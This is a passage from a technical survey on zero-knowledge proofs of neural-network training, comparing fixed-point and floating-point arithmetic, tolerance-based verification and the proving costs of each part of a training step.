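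The exponential growth that the model predicts for unstable directions also did not appear in an experiment by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, made a copy partway through, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both deterministically on the same batches. The distance between the two sets of weights grew, but not exponentially, and the paper leaves open what drives the growth. The recursion is useful for comparing rounding rules and scale factors over short stretches, but it neither bounds nor predicts the final drift of a deep network.

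### How far two floating-point runs diverge

The fair baseline for a fixed-point run's drift is the difference between two floating-point runs that should have been identical. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-14 twice on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. The runs differed only in the last bit of one randomly chosen first-layer weight, a change of roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After three epochs, the models' accuracies were 41.3% and 30.9%. By the end of training, they were 90.0% and 90.1%.

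The experiment then compared 100 models, each trained with a different one-bit change, with models that differed in every source of randomness, including initial weights and data order. Further experiments repeated this comparison for other networks, using 20 models per setting for ImageNet.

| Model and dataset | Runs differ in | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
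|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | One bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| | Everything random | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | One bit | 0.13 | 4.7% |
| | Everything random | 0.18 | 4.8% |
| Small network, MNIST digits | One bit | 0.035 | 0.30% |
| | Everything random | 0.046 | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | One bit | 0.09 | 20.6% |
| | Everything random | 0.10 | 20.7% |

Changing one bit led to as much disagreement as starting from entirely different weights, except on the easy MNIST task. The result was similar for a small language model, where 17.7% of predictions differed after a one-bit change and 17.4% differed with everything random.

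Converting the initial weights to fixed point at S = 2¹⁶ moves each of them by up to 0.0000076, about 15,000 times the one-bit change, and every later step adds more rounding. A fixed-point run should therefore diverge from the matching floating-point run at least as far as the runs in the table diverged from each other.

Linear models are an exception. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear classifier, the whole run stayed close to the original and no test prediction changed. This agrees with the recursion, since a linear classifier's loss has no direction of negative curvature. Adding a single hidden layer produced a standard deviation of 0.28 points in accuracy. We can therefore hope for a close match with floating point when proving logistic regression training, as Garg and colleagues did, but not when proving deep-network training.

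### Differences caused by hardware

Floating-point runs can diverge without any deliberate change. *Verde* (2025) attributes this to the order of additions, which depends on the GPU and on how a tensor is laid out in memory. It presents a library that fixes the order across devices. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, the GPU library cuDNN changed the output of one operation by 0.003% between repetitions. Over a full run, that variation alone led to a standard deviation of 0.22 points in accuracy, and runs disagreed on 10.5% of test images.

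Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, also found that results varied on the same GPU system with the same seeds. GPU nondeterminism accounted for around 74% of the variation in test accuracy across their 50 training runs, according to *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022). Software can now force deterministic results on one type of GPU, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different GPU types can make very different predictions even when their accuracy is similar.

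These differences stay small over short stretches of training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replayed pieces of training runs on ten GPU models, starting each replay from the same saved state. The gradients differed only slightly, and typically differed most early in training. The divergence in the table is wide because small differences accumulate when a run is never reset to a shared state, as in ordinary training.

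### When training is most sensitive

A change has the most effect at the start of training. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, changing a single weight at the start led the two copies of ResNet-20 to solutions separated by a loss barrier, meaning that the loss rises somewhere on the straight line between their weights. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a change about 10% of the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's didn't remove the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

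Summers and Dinneen found less of a decline. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then introduced randomness, the final accuracy varied almost as much as with randomness from the start. One likely reason is that their randomness continued for the rest of the run, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Rounding also happens at every step, so a fixed-point run probably resembles Summers and Dinneen's experiment more closely.

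Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, so the fine-tuning runs that current proof systems target usually start from a more stable point. Language models were less predictable, and on two of five tasks the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training was the most sensitive to changes during fine-tuning. In the ResNet experiments, a longer learning-rate warm-up and larger batches made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Proved AdamW runs may therefore drift further from floating-point training than proved runs of plain gradient descent, apart from the difficulty of representing small second moments.

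### Do different predictions mean different quality?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different seeds. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points.

Most of this variation came from the limited size of the test set. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Accuracy over all possible images of the same kind had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.03 points, with a variance about 20 times smaller than on the test set. A fixed-point model that scores 0.2 points below one floating-point model on such a test could therefore be just as good.

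However, fine-tuning runs of BERT-large, a language model, did differ in real quality, and so did networks tested on data unlike their training data. In those cases, comparing one fixed-point run with one floating-point run reveals little about the effect of the arithmetic.

### ZkAudit's accuracy results

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNet v2 classifiers on three image datasets in fixed point, with a scale factor of 2¹⁵, and compared their test accuracy with that of classifiers trained in 32-bit floating point.

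| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Fixed point | FP32 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 15,557 | 23 | 38.5% | 39.0% | −0.5 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 102 | 79.7% | 80.4% | −0.7 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 196 | 49.8% | 50.4% | −0.6 |

At a scale factor of 2¹³, a small recommender system trained on about 900,000 film ratings matched the mean squared error of FP32 training.

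Results became worse at smaller scale factors, which went from 2¹⁵ down to 1 for the image datasets and from 2¹³ down to 2¹⁰ for the recommender. Lowering the factor reduced the precision of the whole computation at once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lost weight updates from that of errors in softmax or in the matrix products.

The accuracy losses at a scale factor of 2¹⁵ are small, but the paper gives no error bars or results for repeated runs, so their exact size is uncertain. If exactly one of two equally good models is right on 10% of 5,000 test images, their accuracies will typically differ by about 0.45 points by chance. All three gaps favour floating point, but even if the methods were equally good, three gaps would all favour the same method one time in four. The results are stronger evidence against a collapse in accuracy at this scale factor than they are for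 a loss of half a point.

A better test would be to train several models in each arithmetic and compare their average accuracy. With the standard deviation of about 0.2 points that Summers and Dinneen measured for ResNet-14, three runs in each arithmetic would give the difference a standard error of about 0.16 points. The test should also check whether a fixed-point model disagrees with a floating-point one more often than two floating-point models disagree with each other. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues don't report disagreement between models.

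They ran the complete training in fixed point but didn't prove any of these runs in full. Instead, they timed proofs of gradient-descent steps on single examples and estimated the cost of proving the rest. At the 328 seconds per image given earlier, proving one pass over the skin-disease images would take about 59 days on one machine. The missing proofs don't affect the accuracy figures, as long as the training program and the constraints use exactly the same arithmetic.

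### The language-model results of VFT

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* compares VFT with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning under the same settings. The runs used AdamW for one epoch, on either 200,000 English examples or 120,000 English and Chinese ones. The figures are averages over three seeds. ROUGE-L and BLEU measure, from 0 to 100, how much a model's text overlaps with a reference answer.

| Data and adapter rank | Perplexity | ROUGE-L (points) | BLEU (points) |
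|---|---|---|---|
| English, 8 | +2.2% ± 0.6 | −0.12 ± 0.05 | −0.09 ± 0.04 |
| English, 16 | +2.9% ± 0.7 | −0.18 ± 0.06 | −0.12 ± 0.05 |
| English and Chinese, 8 | +2.5% ± 0.7 | −0.14 ± 0.05 | −0.10 ± 0.05 |
| English and Chinese, 16 | +3.0% ± 0.8 | −0.20 ± 0.06 | −0.13 ± 0.05 |

In pairwise comparisons on open-ended prompts, the VFT model trained on English data with rank 8 won 49.6% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Its calibration error was 0.4 points higher, meaning its probabilities were slightly less reliable.

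The change in text quality is tiny, but the rise in perplexity is several times its standard deviation, so it probably reflects a real decline and not just variation between seeds. A 2.2% rise in perplexity means the average loss per token is about 0.022 higher. Fixed-point rounding explains only part of this, since the increase was still 2.1% with 20 fractional bits. The softmax and GELU approximations, or the paper's shortcut for the backward pass, could account for much of the rest.

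*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* labels these runs as proved, but its step counts are inconsistent. One epoch over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 has 3,125 steps, whereas the epoch proofs in its performance results cover 10,000. It is therefore unclear whether the runs that produced the perplexity figures have complete proofs. The paper also doesn't name the base model, so no one can repeat the comparison.

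Both papers' main results are for relatively short runs, and VFT and the image classifiers started from pre-trained models. Training a large model from random weights would involve many more rounding steps and would include the early phase, when small changes matter most. These results do not show how a constant scale factor would perform over a full pre-training run of a language model, and neither does Shalby and colleagues' 8-bit training, whose scales depend on the data.

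### Which model the proof covers

A trainer who wants to use the proof has to release the weights from the fixed-point run. If a company trains a model in floating point, repeats the training in fixed point to obtain a proof, and then sells the floating-point model, the hash of that model's weights won't match the commitment in the proof. The company can't fix this by committing to the floating-point weights, because they don't satisfy the equations of the last update.

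Customers can still run the proved model on ordinary hardware. FP32 represents every integer of up to 24 bits exactly, so at S = 2¹⁶ it can store every weight between −256 and 256 without error. BF16 values near 0.1 are 32 units apart, so converting to BF16 can move a weight there by up to 16 units, and it changes the hash. A converted model, or the exact weights run in floating point, will usually produce outputs close to those of the proved model, because the rounding errors don't carry through thousands of further training steps.

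An audit of the proved weights likewise gives no exact result for a floating-point sibling. If the sibling was trained honestly, its overall accuracy is probably within a fraction of a point of the proved model's, but its individual decisions may differ, as the disagreement on 10 to 20% of images shows. One audit that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose tests whether a recommender ranks a particular item unusually low, and the result could differ between two siblings with the same average error.

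Similar accuracy also can't show that the sibling was trained honestly. Su and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered some gradients to change a model's predictions on ten chosen examples. All ten attacks succeeded on both a ResNet-152 image classifier and the language model Qwen3-4B. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model's accuracy on individual tokens changed by 0.02 points. A floating-point model could have been altered this way, or trained on different data, and still score the same as the proved one.

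Sensitivity to small changes also complicates audits that compare two training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest proving one run with the original data and another with altered data, to measure how the alteration affects a recommender's output. Fixed-point arithmetic makes each run exactly repeatable, but it doesn't make training less sensitive. In a deep network, removing a single example could change many predictions only because it disturbs the run, as flipping one bit does. To separate that disturbance from the influence of the data, the auditor would need several pairs of runs with different seeds, and the trainer would have to prove all of them.

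## Can a proof cover a run that was trained in floating point?

A proof can cover floating-point training, but each method has a serious drawback. Reproducing the hardware's arithmetic exactly takes far more constraints than fixed point does. If the proof instead allows the floating-point weights to differ slightly from a fixed-point calculation, the trainer could deliberately change the weights within that allowance. A proof about the finished model avoids both problems, but it does not show how the trainer produced that model.

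### One addition and one multiplication

A floating-point number is an integer, the significand, times a power of two. In FP32, the significand of an ordinary number has 24 bits, and the top bit is always 1. The steps are easier to follow in a toy format with four-bit significands, which run from 8 to 15. In this format 104 is 13 × 2³ and 11 is 11 × 2⁰. Adding them takes three steps:

1. Align the exponents. In units of 2⁰, the first number is 13 × 8 = 104, so the sum is 115.
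2. Normalise. In binary, 115 has seven bits and the format holds four, so three have to go.
3. Round. Since 115 = 14 × 8 + 3, and 3 is less than half of 8, the result is 14 × 2³ = 112.

Multiplication needs no alignment. The significands multiply to 13 × 11 = 143, and the exponents add up to 3. Dropping four of the product's eight bits divides it by 16, which leaves 8 with a remainder of 15. This rounds up to 9, so the result is 9 × 2⁷ = 1,152 instead of the exact 1,144.

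Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs*, turned these steps into constraints that follow IEEE 754, the standard that defines FP32. Their purpose was to let people prove that they are in a certain region without revealing exactly where. For an FP32 addition, the constraints work as follows:

- **Alignment.** A range check shows which exponent is larger, and a lookup supplies the power of two for the difference. The circuit treats any difference above 26 as 26, because the rounded result is the same.
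- **Normalisation.** The sum has up to 51 bits, but subtraction can cancel many of the leading ones. The prover supplies the shift that moves the first 1 to the top position. A range check on the shifted sum minus 2⁵⁰ confirms it.
- **Rounding.** The prover splits the shifted sum into the 24 bits to keep and the remainder. Ties go to the even neighbour, so the constraints also use the last bit kept.

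Further constraints cover zeros, infinities and invalid results. The product of two 24-bit significands has either 47 or 48 bits, so multiplication needs only one extra bit to determine the shift. The constraint counts per operation in the table exclude about 300 constraints that all operations share for the lookup tables.

| Operation | FP32 | FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 85 | 113 |
| Multiplication | 64 | 88 |
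| Division | 76 | 98 |
| Square root | 45 | 61 |
| Comparison | 33 | 37 |

The circuits passed every case in a standard test suite, with 46,464 cases for each operation on two numbers.

Exact floating point would remove several of fixed point's difficulties. An Adam second moment of 10⁻⁹ or an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ would not round to zero, because each number has its own exponent. Floating-point division and square roots also need no more constraints than addition does.

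The problem is the matrix products, because floating point rounds after every addition. In fixed point, the program rounds only after adding up each dot product, so sumcheck can verify a whole matrix product at once. One training step of zkDL's test network has about 1.8 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. Proving these operations in floating point would take about 270 billion constraints, whereas zkDL's ReLU protocol commits to about 50 million bits for the same step. Training with BF16 inputs and FP32 sums would help a little, because the product of two 8-bit significands fits into FP32 without rounding, but the additions alone would still take about 150 billion constraints.

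### The order of summation

The order of the terms can change a floating-point sum, and IEEE 754 specifies the result of each addition but not the order. GPUs split a long sum into blocks whose sizes depend on the device and the software. Some matrix units also add several products before rounding, which no sequence of standard additions reproduces exactly. The declared program would therefore have to include the order and internal precision of every sum in every layer.

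If the hardware used a different order of operations from the one in the program, even an honest trainer would usually have no valid witness, since a single differing bit violates a constraint. Leaving the order open in the program would let a dishonest prover choose whichever order gave the most useful result. The trainer would need to use software that enforces one order, such as the library in *Verde*, from the first step.

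### Proving an error bound for each operation

A cheaper alternative is to prove that each operation is nearly right, without proving how it was rounded. Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*, require only that the result c of multiplying a and b satisfies

|c − ab| ≤ δ|ab|,

where δ is about 2⁻²⁴ for FP32. Addition has a matching condition.

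Their protocol rewrites each inequality as the statement that some integer z is positive. An integer z is positive exactly when 4z − 3 is a sum of three squares. For example, z = 5 gives 17 = 4² + 1² + 0². The prover supplies the three numbers being squared instead of splitting z into bits. But every element of a finite field is a sum of squares, so the protocol must also show that these numbers are small. It checks many of them at once by testing combinations with small random coefficients.

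An FP32 addition then has size 89 and a multiplication has size 35, compared with 2,456 and 8,854 gates in an earlier conversion to binary circuits. Garg, Jain and colleagues estimate that proving would be about 57 times faster. Later exact circuits by Ernstberger and colleagues are similar in size, although the two papers measure size differently. The saving from giving up exact rounding may therefore now be modest.

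The bound also gives the prover some choice in how to round. Just below 2, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, and the permitted error is almost as large, so either neighbour of the exact result usually passes. Garg, Jain and colleagues argue that a program stable under ordinary rounding should also be stable under any errors of this size. That is reasonable for much of scientific computing, but deep-network training isn't stable in this sense. Summers and Dinneen found that changing the last bit of one weight produced models that disagreed on about 10% of test images. A prover could therefore try many combinations of permitted roundings and keep the model it liked best.

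More recent work makes approximation part of the proof system. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use relative-error bounds to prove the non-linear layers of inference in 64-bit floating point, which avoids the loss of precision from converting a model to fixed point. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) lets the verifier accept each round of sumcheck if the two sides of the equation differ by at most δ.

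This makes cheating easier than in a finite field. Suppose a prover claims that a sum is 24 when it is 23. In a large field, a random check almost certainly exposes the false polynomial. With real numbers, the false polynomial only has to be close to the true one at the point being checked. If it exceeds the true one by x², its errors at 0 and 1 add up to 1, the difference between 24 and 23. At a random point between 0 and 1, the error is below 0.01 one time in ten. The protocol's soundness therefore depends on how small δ is compared with the error in the original claim.

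*Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to constraints, with a proof system that allows them to hold approximately. It reports improvements of several orders of magnitude over natural baselines for numerical computations.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends approximate sumcheck to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. The verifier always accepts an honest proof of a result within Δ₀ of the exact one, and with high probability it rejects a result that is off by more than a larger threshold Δ. The protocol sets each layer's error allowance by working backwards from the final check, because small allowances could add up across layers. An output error above Δ then stays larger than the allowance at every later stage, except with small probability. The number of bits needed grows roughly in proportion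 to the circuit's depth.

This is a theoretical result, and two obstacles limit its use for training. First, training uses operations other than addition and multiplication, such as ReLU comparisons and Adam's square roots. Second, the thresholds measure distance from the exact result, and a long floating-point run of a deep network ends far from the weights that exact arithmetic would give. An honest trainer would therefore fail the test unless Δ were too large to be useful. Approximate proofs look more promising for one or a few steps from weights the trainer has already committed to.

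### Committing to each floating-point checkpoint

The trainer can run the whole training in floating point and commit to the weights W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on after each step. For every step, the prover then computes the fixed-point update from the committed weights Wₜ and uses range checks to show that

|Wₜ₊₁ − Step(Wₜ)| ≤ τ

for every weight, where τ is a public tolerance and Step also uses the committed batch and optimizer state. The last commitment can match the released floating-point weights exactly. At a scale factor of 2¹⁴⁹, every FP32 number is an integer, and weights of ordinary size fit easily into a 255-bit field.

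Restarting from each checkpoint prevents drift from accumulating. In an ordinary fixed-point run, each step carries forward the differences from earlier steps and may enlarge them. Here the fixed-point calculation always starts from the trainer's own weights, so if the trainer is honest, any difference comes from one step only.

Most of these differences should be small, but some will be large. If rounding moves a ReLU input across zero, the update to one weight can change by 131 units at S = 2¹⁶, as in the earlier example of drift. Adam has a similar problem at its first step, when each weight moves by about η in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. If rounding reverses the sign of a tiny gradient, the two results differ by 2η, which is also 131 units for η = 0.001. A tolerance of one unit would reject these honest steps.

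The method also adds to the work of a fixed-point proof. For zkDL's test network, it needs another 10.5 million range checks per step, and about three times as many if the tolerance also applies to Adam's two averages. The weights take 42 megabytes in FP32, so storing them after each of 100,000 steps requires 4.2 terabytes.

### How much a tolerance lets through

A range check accepts any error within its tolerance, whether it comes from rounding or a deliberate change. With a tolerance of one unit at S = 2¹⁶, a dishonest prover can move each weight by one unit at every step, choosing the direction separately for each weight. Over 100,000 steps, this can shift every weight by 100,000/65,536, or about 1.5. Rounding errors in an honest run mostly cancel, and their typical sum over the same number of steps is about 91 units, or 0.0014.

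Training can undo part of such a shift. If the loss has a curvature of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the gradient pulls the weight back, so a push of one unit per step moves it by at most about 100 units. In flat directions, the gradient doesn't pull the weight back, and it can shift by the full 1.5. Most weights in a large network are much smaller than 1, so shifts of that size are enough to replace the trained model with a different one.

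A coarser number format makes the problem worse. Unless the proof reproduces BF16 rounding, the tolerance for BF16 weights near 0.1 would have to allow for rounding errors of up to 16 units, which permits a total shift of about 24 over the run.

Several changes would reduce the slack:

- **A finer scale.** One unit at 2²⁴ adds up to only 0.006 over 100,000 steps. But a tolerance this tight rejects more honest steps in which a ReLU switches.
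- **Fewer comparisons.** If rounding errors are independent, the honest difference after 100 steps is about ten times that of a single step. A tolerance ten times as wide, applied once every 100 steps, cuts the total slack to a tenth. This stops working once the training amplifies the differences.
- **A limit on the total.** The proof could add up each weight's deviations over the run and require the sum to stay below 1,000 units, or 0.015. Errors that always have the same sign would exceed this limit even in an honest run, so the fixed-point calculation would need extra precision.

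None of these restores ordinary soundness, because the prover can still choose any path within the permitted band. Su and colleagues report that attackers have already defeated checks that accept training results within a tolerance. A cryptographic proof ensures that every step stays within the band, but it doesn't prevent attacks that work within those limits.

### The acceptance interval of VFT

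The VFT system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a tolerance of this kind. Its verifier turns the update equation into an inequality for each weight, with tolerance τ = δ + ε, where δ is the permitted softmax error and ε is the accumulated fixed-point error. The software collects data from a PyTorch run and keeps fixed-point copies of the tensors, so the tolerance may partly serve to cover the gap between the run and the copies.

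With the default δ of 0.003, the tolerance τ is at least 0.003, or 49 units at 14 fractional bits. If the verifier applies this tolerance to the weights at every step, as the formula implies, the allowed error adds up to more than 9 over 3,125 steps. A typical AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.0001 moves a weight by about 0.0001, about a thirtieth of the tolerance. A prover could therefore leave every weight unchanged and still satisfy the inequality.

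The formula probably combines incompatible quantities, since δ measures an error in probabilities and τ measures a difference in weights. In plain gradient descent, a probability error passes through the backward pass, and the update then multiplies it by the small learning rate. With activations of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, an error of 0.003 in the output layer's gradient changes a weight by only 0.0000003. Adam can enlarge small errors, so its tolerance would need a separate derivation.

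The paper's soundness claim holds only within these tolerances. The paper also states that skipping an update makes the proof fail, but that requires much tighter tolerances than the formula gives. The test with altered hyperparameters doesn't show whether the tolerances are tight enough, because the circuit checks hyperparameters against a public list regardless of the tolerance.

### Proving closeness to an optimum

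For some models, the data and the loss function determine a single best set of weights, so a proof can ignore how training reached them. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove that a committed model w lies within a distance ε of the optimum w*. This property, which they call optimum vicinity, doesn't depend on the hardware, the number format or the optimizer.

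The method requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward by at least some amount λ in every direction. Adding the common penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to any convex loss ensures this. The gradient is zero at the optimum and grows by at least λ per unit of distance, so

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/λ.

The prover therefore has to compute only one gradient over the dataset, at the final weights. Suppose the loss for a single weight is ½(w − 3)² + ¼w², so λ = 0.5. The gradient is 1.5w − 3 and the optimum is 2. At w = 2.01, the gradient is 0.015 and the bound is 0.03, which is valid but three times the true distance of 0.01.

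Fixed-point rounding could make the gradient look smaller than it is. To prevent this, the proof carries a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up, for every value. At S = 16, for example, 5 × 5 = 25 rescales to the interval from 1 to 2. Rounding can then make the bound looser but never false. For logistic regression, the proof approximates the sigmoid with two piecewise-linear functions, one below the true curve and one above it. The paper's printed recipe for the upper function mistakenly uses lines that lie below the curve between the outer regions. An implementation has to replace them with lines above the curve, as the paper's general rules require.

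Tan and colleagues tested logistic regression on five datasets with 30,000 to about one million examples. They proved values of ε between 0.0073 and 0.0084, which took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours. Proving 1,000 passes over the data instead would require Boolean circuits about 246 times larger, or about four times as many multiplications in an arithmetic version.

The main motivation is that a prover who picks the random seed can train many models and keep a convenient one. On one dataset, 13.5% of the examples that the reference model had classified with some confidence received the opposite prediction under at least one of 1,000 seeds. In a test with 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum, no prediction at that confidence level changed.

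The seed results are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper. On census data, 1,000 fully trained models all had a bound below 0.00001, so their predictions must have been almost identical. Yet changing the seed reversed 3.7% of the confident predictions on the same dataset. The seed experiment must have used less thoroughly trained models or changed more than the seed. If a convex model is trained to convergence, a prover can change little by choosing the seed.

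The method also covers support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. Their usual loss has a kink where the gradient jumps, and the bound remains valid there but can be very loose. With the loss max(0, 1 − w) + ¼w², the optimum is w = 1. At w = 1.001, the gradient is about 0.5 and the bound is about 1, although the true distance from the optimum is 0.001.

Tan and colleagues state that their technique can't apply to neural networks such as those in Kaizen, because a small gradient in a deep network may occur near any of many minima, or near a point that isn't a minimum. They cite work that rewrites some networks as convex problems, but they tested only the two linear models.

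Even for a convex model, the proof shows only that the model is close to the optimum for the committed dataset. That may be all the verifier needs for many uses of logistic regression. The proof doesn't show which algorithm the trainer ran, how many steps it took or how much computing power it used. It also doesn't show that the model came from the committed data, because different datasets can have the same optimum. For example, the constant that best fits the numbers 1 and 3 is 2, which is also the best fit for 0 and 4.

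### Proving only the model's loss

zkLLMPoT, the forward-only system of Liang and colleagues, applies to language models of any training history. The auditor chooses a loss function and an acceptable range before the trainer commits to the weights, and reveals the test sequences only afterwards, so the trainer can't fit the model to them. After the audit the sequences are no longer secret, so a later version of the model needs new ones.

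The trainer can use any floating-point hardware, but the proof applies to an integer copy of the weights. Connecting that copy to the released model would require a further proof that each integer is the correctly rounded floating-point weight.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, run on 512 tokens, committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds and proving takes 41 to 59 seconds. For 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. Verification takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate timings for each kind of operation, measured on synthetic numbers and partly interpolated, not timings of complete audits. The times don't depend on the number of training steps, whereas proofs of training take similar or greater effort for every step.

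A loss test can give evidence that a model has learned something. Liang and colleagues cite earlier results in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a much larger change than fixed-point rounding should cause. The auditor can also compare the model with a committed earlier version, or compare its losses on two groups of people.

But the proof doesn't cover how the trainer produced the weights, so the company could have copied the model from someone else, and a regulator could not use the certificate to check a limit on training compute. An average loss can also miss changes to a few selected answers. In the simulated attacks by Su and colleagues described earlier, such changes hardly affected overall accuracy.

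Liang and colleagues suggest checking whether a model was trained on a particular text by measuring its loss on that text, since an unusually low loss can mean that the model has memorised it. This is weak evidence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites arguments that such tests cannot reliably show whether a model was trained on a given record, especially if the model is large. An auditor who needs to know what a model was trained on still needs a proof that links the updates to committed data.

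## Which parts of a training step cost the most to prove?

If a training step updates every weight and the batch is small, the optimizer needs the most range checks. With large batches, long sequences or adapters, the activations need more than the optimizer. The matrix products contain most of the arithmetic, but with sumcheck they take relatively little work to prove, apart from opening the commitments to the weights.

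### Counting the work in one step

At a batch size of 64, the matrix products in one training step of zkDL's test network take about 1.8 billion multiplications. The prover has to compute these products once to obtain the witness, but the sumchecks mainly require passes over the matrices, which cover about 32 million entries in all.

Roundings and comparisons have no such shortcut. Each hidden activation needs five checks. Rescaling Z and the incoming gradient dA takes four range checks, one for each result and one for each remainder, and the ReLU adds a sign test. The table compares this count with the per-weight counts for the three optimizers.

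| Part of the step | Number of values | Checks per value | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and rescaling, both passes | 0.52 million activations | 5 | 2.6 million |
| Plain gradient descent | 10.5 million weights | 3 | 31.5 million |
| Momentum | 10.5 million weights | 5 | 52.5 million |
| Adam | 10.5 million weights | 13 | 136.5 million |

The plain gradient descent update needs 12 times as many checks as the activations, and the Adam update needs 52 times as many. Momentum adds two checks per parameter to plain gradient descent, both for the division that updates its running average. Adam adds eight more, five of them for the second moment and its square root.

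These counts treat all checks alike, although a check on a 38-bit remainder takes more work than one on a 16-bit remainder. zkDL's published timings include the first row of the table but none of the others.

### Batch size, sequence length and adapters

Larger batches increase the activations' share of the checks. In the test network, the activations need as many checks as the optimizer update at a batch size of about 770 for plain gradient descent, about 1,280 for momentum and about 3,330 for Adam.

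The next table gives the count for other cases, in millions of checks. The transformer layer has the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, with a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and a feed-forward width of 11,008. Its activation count covers the attention weights and the feed-forward activations. Five checks per value is too low for attention, because softmax adds an exponential and a division.

| Case | Adam | Activations |
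|---|---|---|
| zkDL's network, batch of 64 | 136.5 | 2.6 |
| zkDL's network, batch of 1,024 | 136.5 | 42 |
| 3 × 3 convolution, 64 channels in and out, 64 images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.5 | 21 |
| Transformer layer, all weights trained, 2,048 tokens | 2,631 | 784 |
| Same layer, rank-8 adapter on the value matrix, 2,048 tokens | 0.9 | 784 |
| Same adapter, 64 tokens | 0.9 | 4.2 |

A convolution uses each weight at every position in the image, so it has few weights and many activations. In a transformer, the number of feed-forward activations grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens. In this layer, the attention weights outnumber the feed-forward activations once the sequence is longer than 344 tokens.

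When a step trains only adapters, the optimizer accounts for very few of the checks. At 2,048 tokens, the choice between Adam and plain gradient descent affects less than 0.1% of them. When a step trains all the weights, Adam needs more checks than the activations do for a single sequence, but fewer for a batch of 64 sequences.

### Where the time goes in measured proofs

Xia and colleagues' measurements of VeriLoRA on one 80-gigabyte A100 GPU are the best evidence on a recent system. The table converts the time shares they reported for a 7-billion-parameter model into seconds.

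| Part of the proof | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening commitments to the weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Computing the witness | 1.4 s | 40 s |
| Lookups, sumchecks, new commitments and the rest | 19 s | 146 s |
| Total | 38.0 s | 253 s |

The work in the first row also comes from the matrix products, because every sumcheck that involves a weight matrix ends with an opening of that matrix's commitment. If the weights are frozen, the prover doesn't have to commit to them again, but it still has to open the commitments. This work doesn't depend on the sequence length, so the time per token falls from 0.59 seconds to 0.12 as sequences get longer.

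Lookups took 27 to 39% of the time, depending on sequence length and model size, and some may be avoidable. For each value that enters the SwiGLU activation, Liao and colleagues describe one lookup for the input-output pair, one for the split into a rounded value and a remainder, and one for the remainder. They repeat all three for the derivative. The lookup for the split is redundant because a linear equation and the other two lookups already imply it. A joint table for the activation and its derivative, plus one check on the remainder, would reduce the six lookups to two.

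Even if lookups took no time, the prover would be at most about 1.6 times as fast. Xia and colleagues cite a similar limit for Chimera, a GPU system that made sumcheck eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster.

Other proof systems have different bottlenecks. In a test that used Expander to prove one transformer block, sumchecks took 80 to 85% of the time, and commitments and openings together took at most 5.5%. The test covered only inference and ran on a CPU.

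*Certified but Private* (2026), which proves guarantees about how a trained network behaves, reports the opposite pattern. For a ReLU network with three layers of 20 neurons, lookups took 43.6 of 45.1 seconds and matrix products took 0.35. With 1,024 neurons per layer, lookups took 66.1 of 107 seconds and matrix products took 8.5. Lookups took only 1.5 times as long with 51 times as many neurons, so most of the lookup time in the small network probably went into the tables themselves.

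### The price of precision

A table that lists every permitted value doubles in size with each extra bit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the effect on proofs of one gradient-descent step for a single example:

| Scale factor | MobileNet v2, one image | Recommender, one rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹¹ | | 3.16 s |
| 2¹² | 47.5 s | 5.54 s |
| 2¹³ | 87.8 s | 10.49 s |
| 2¹⁴ | 167.0 s | 23.79 s |
| 2¹⁵ | 328.3 s | |

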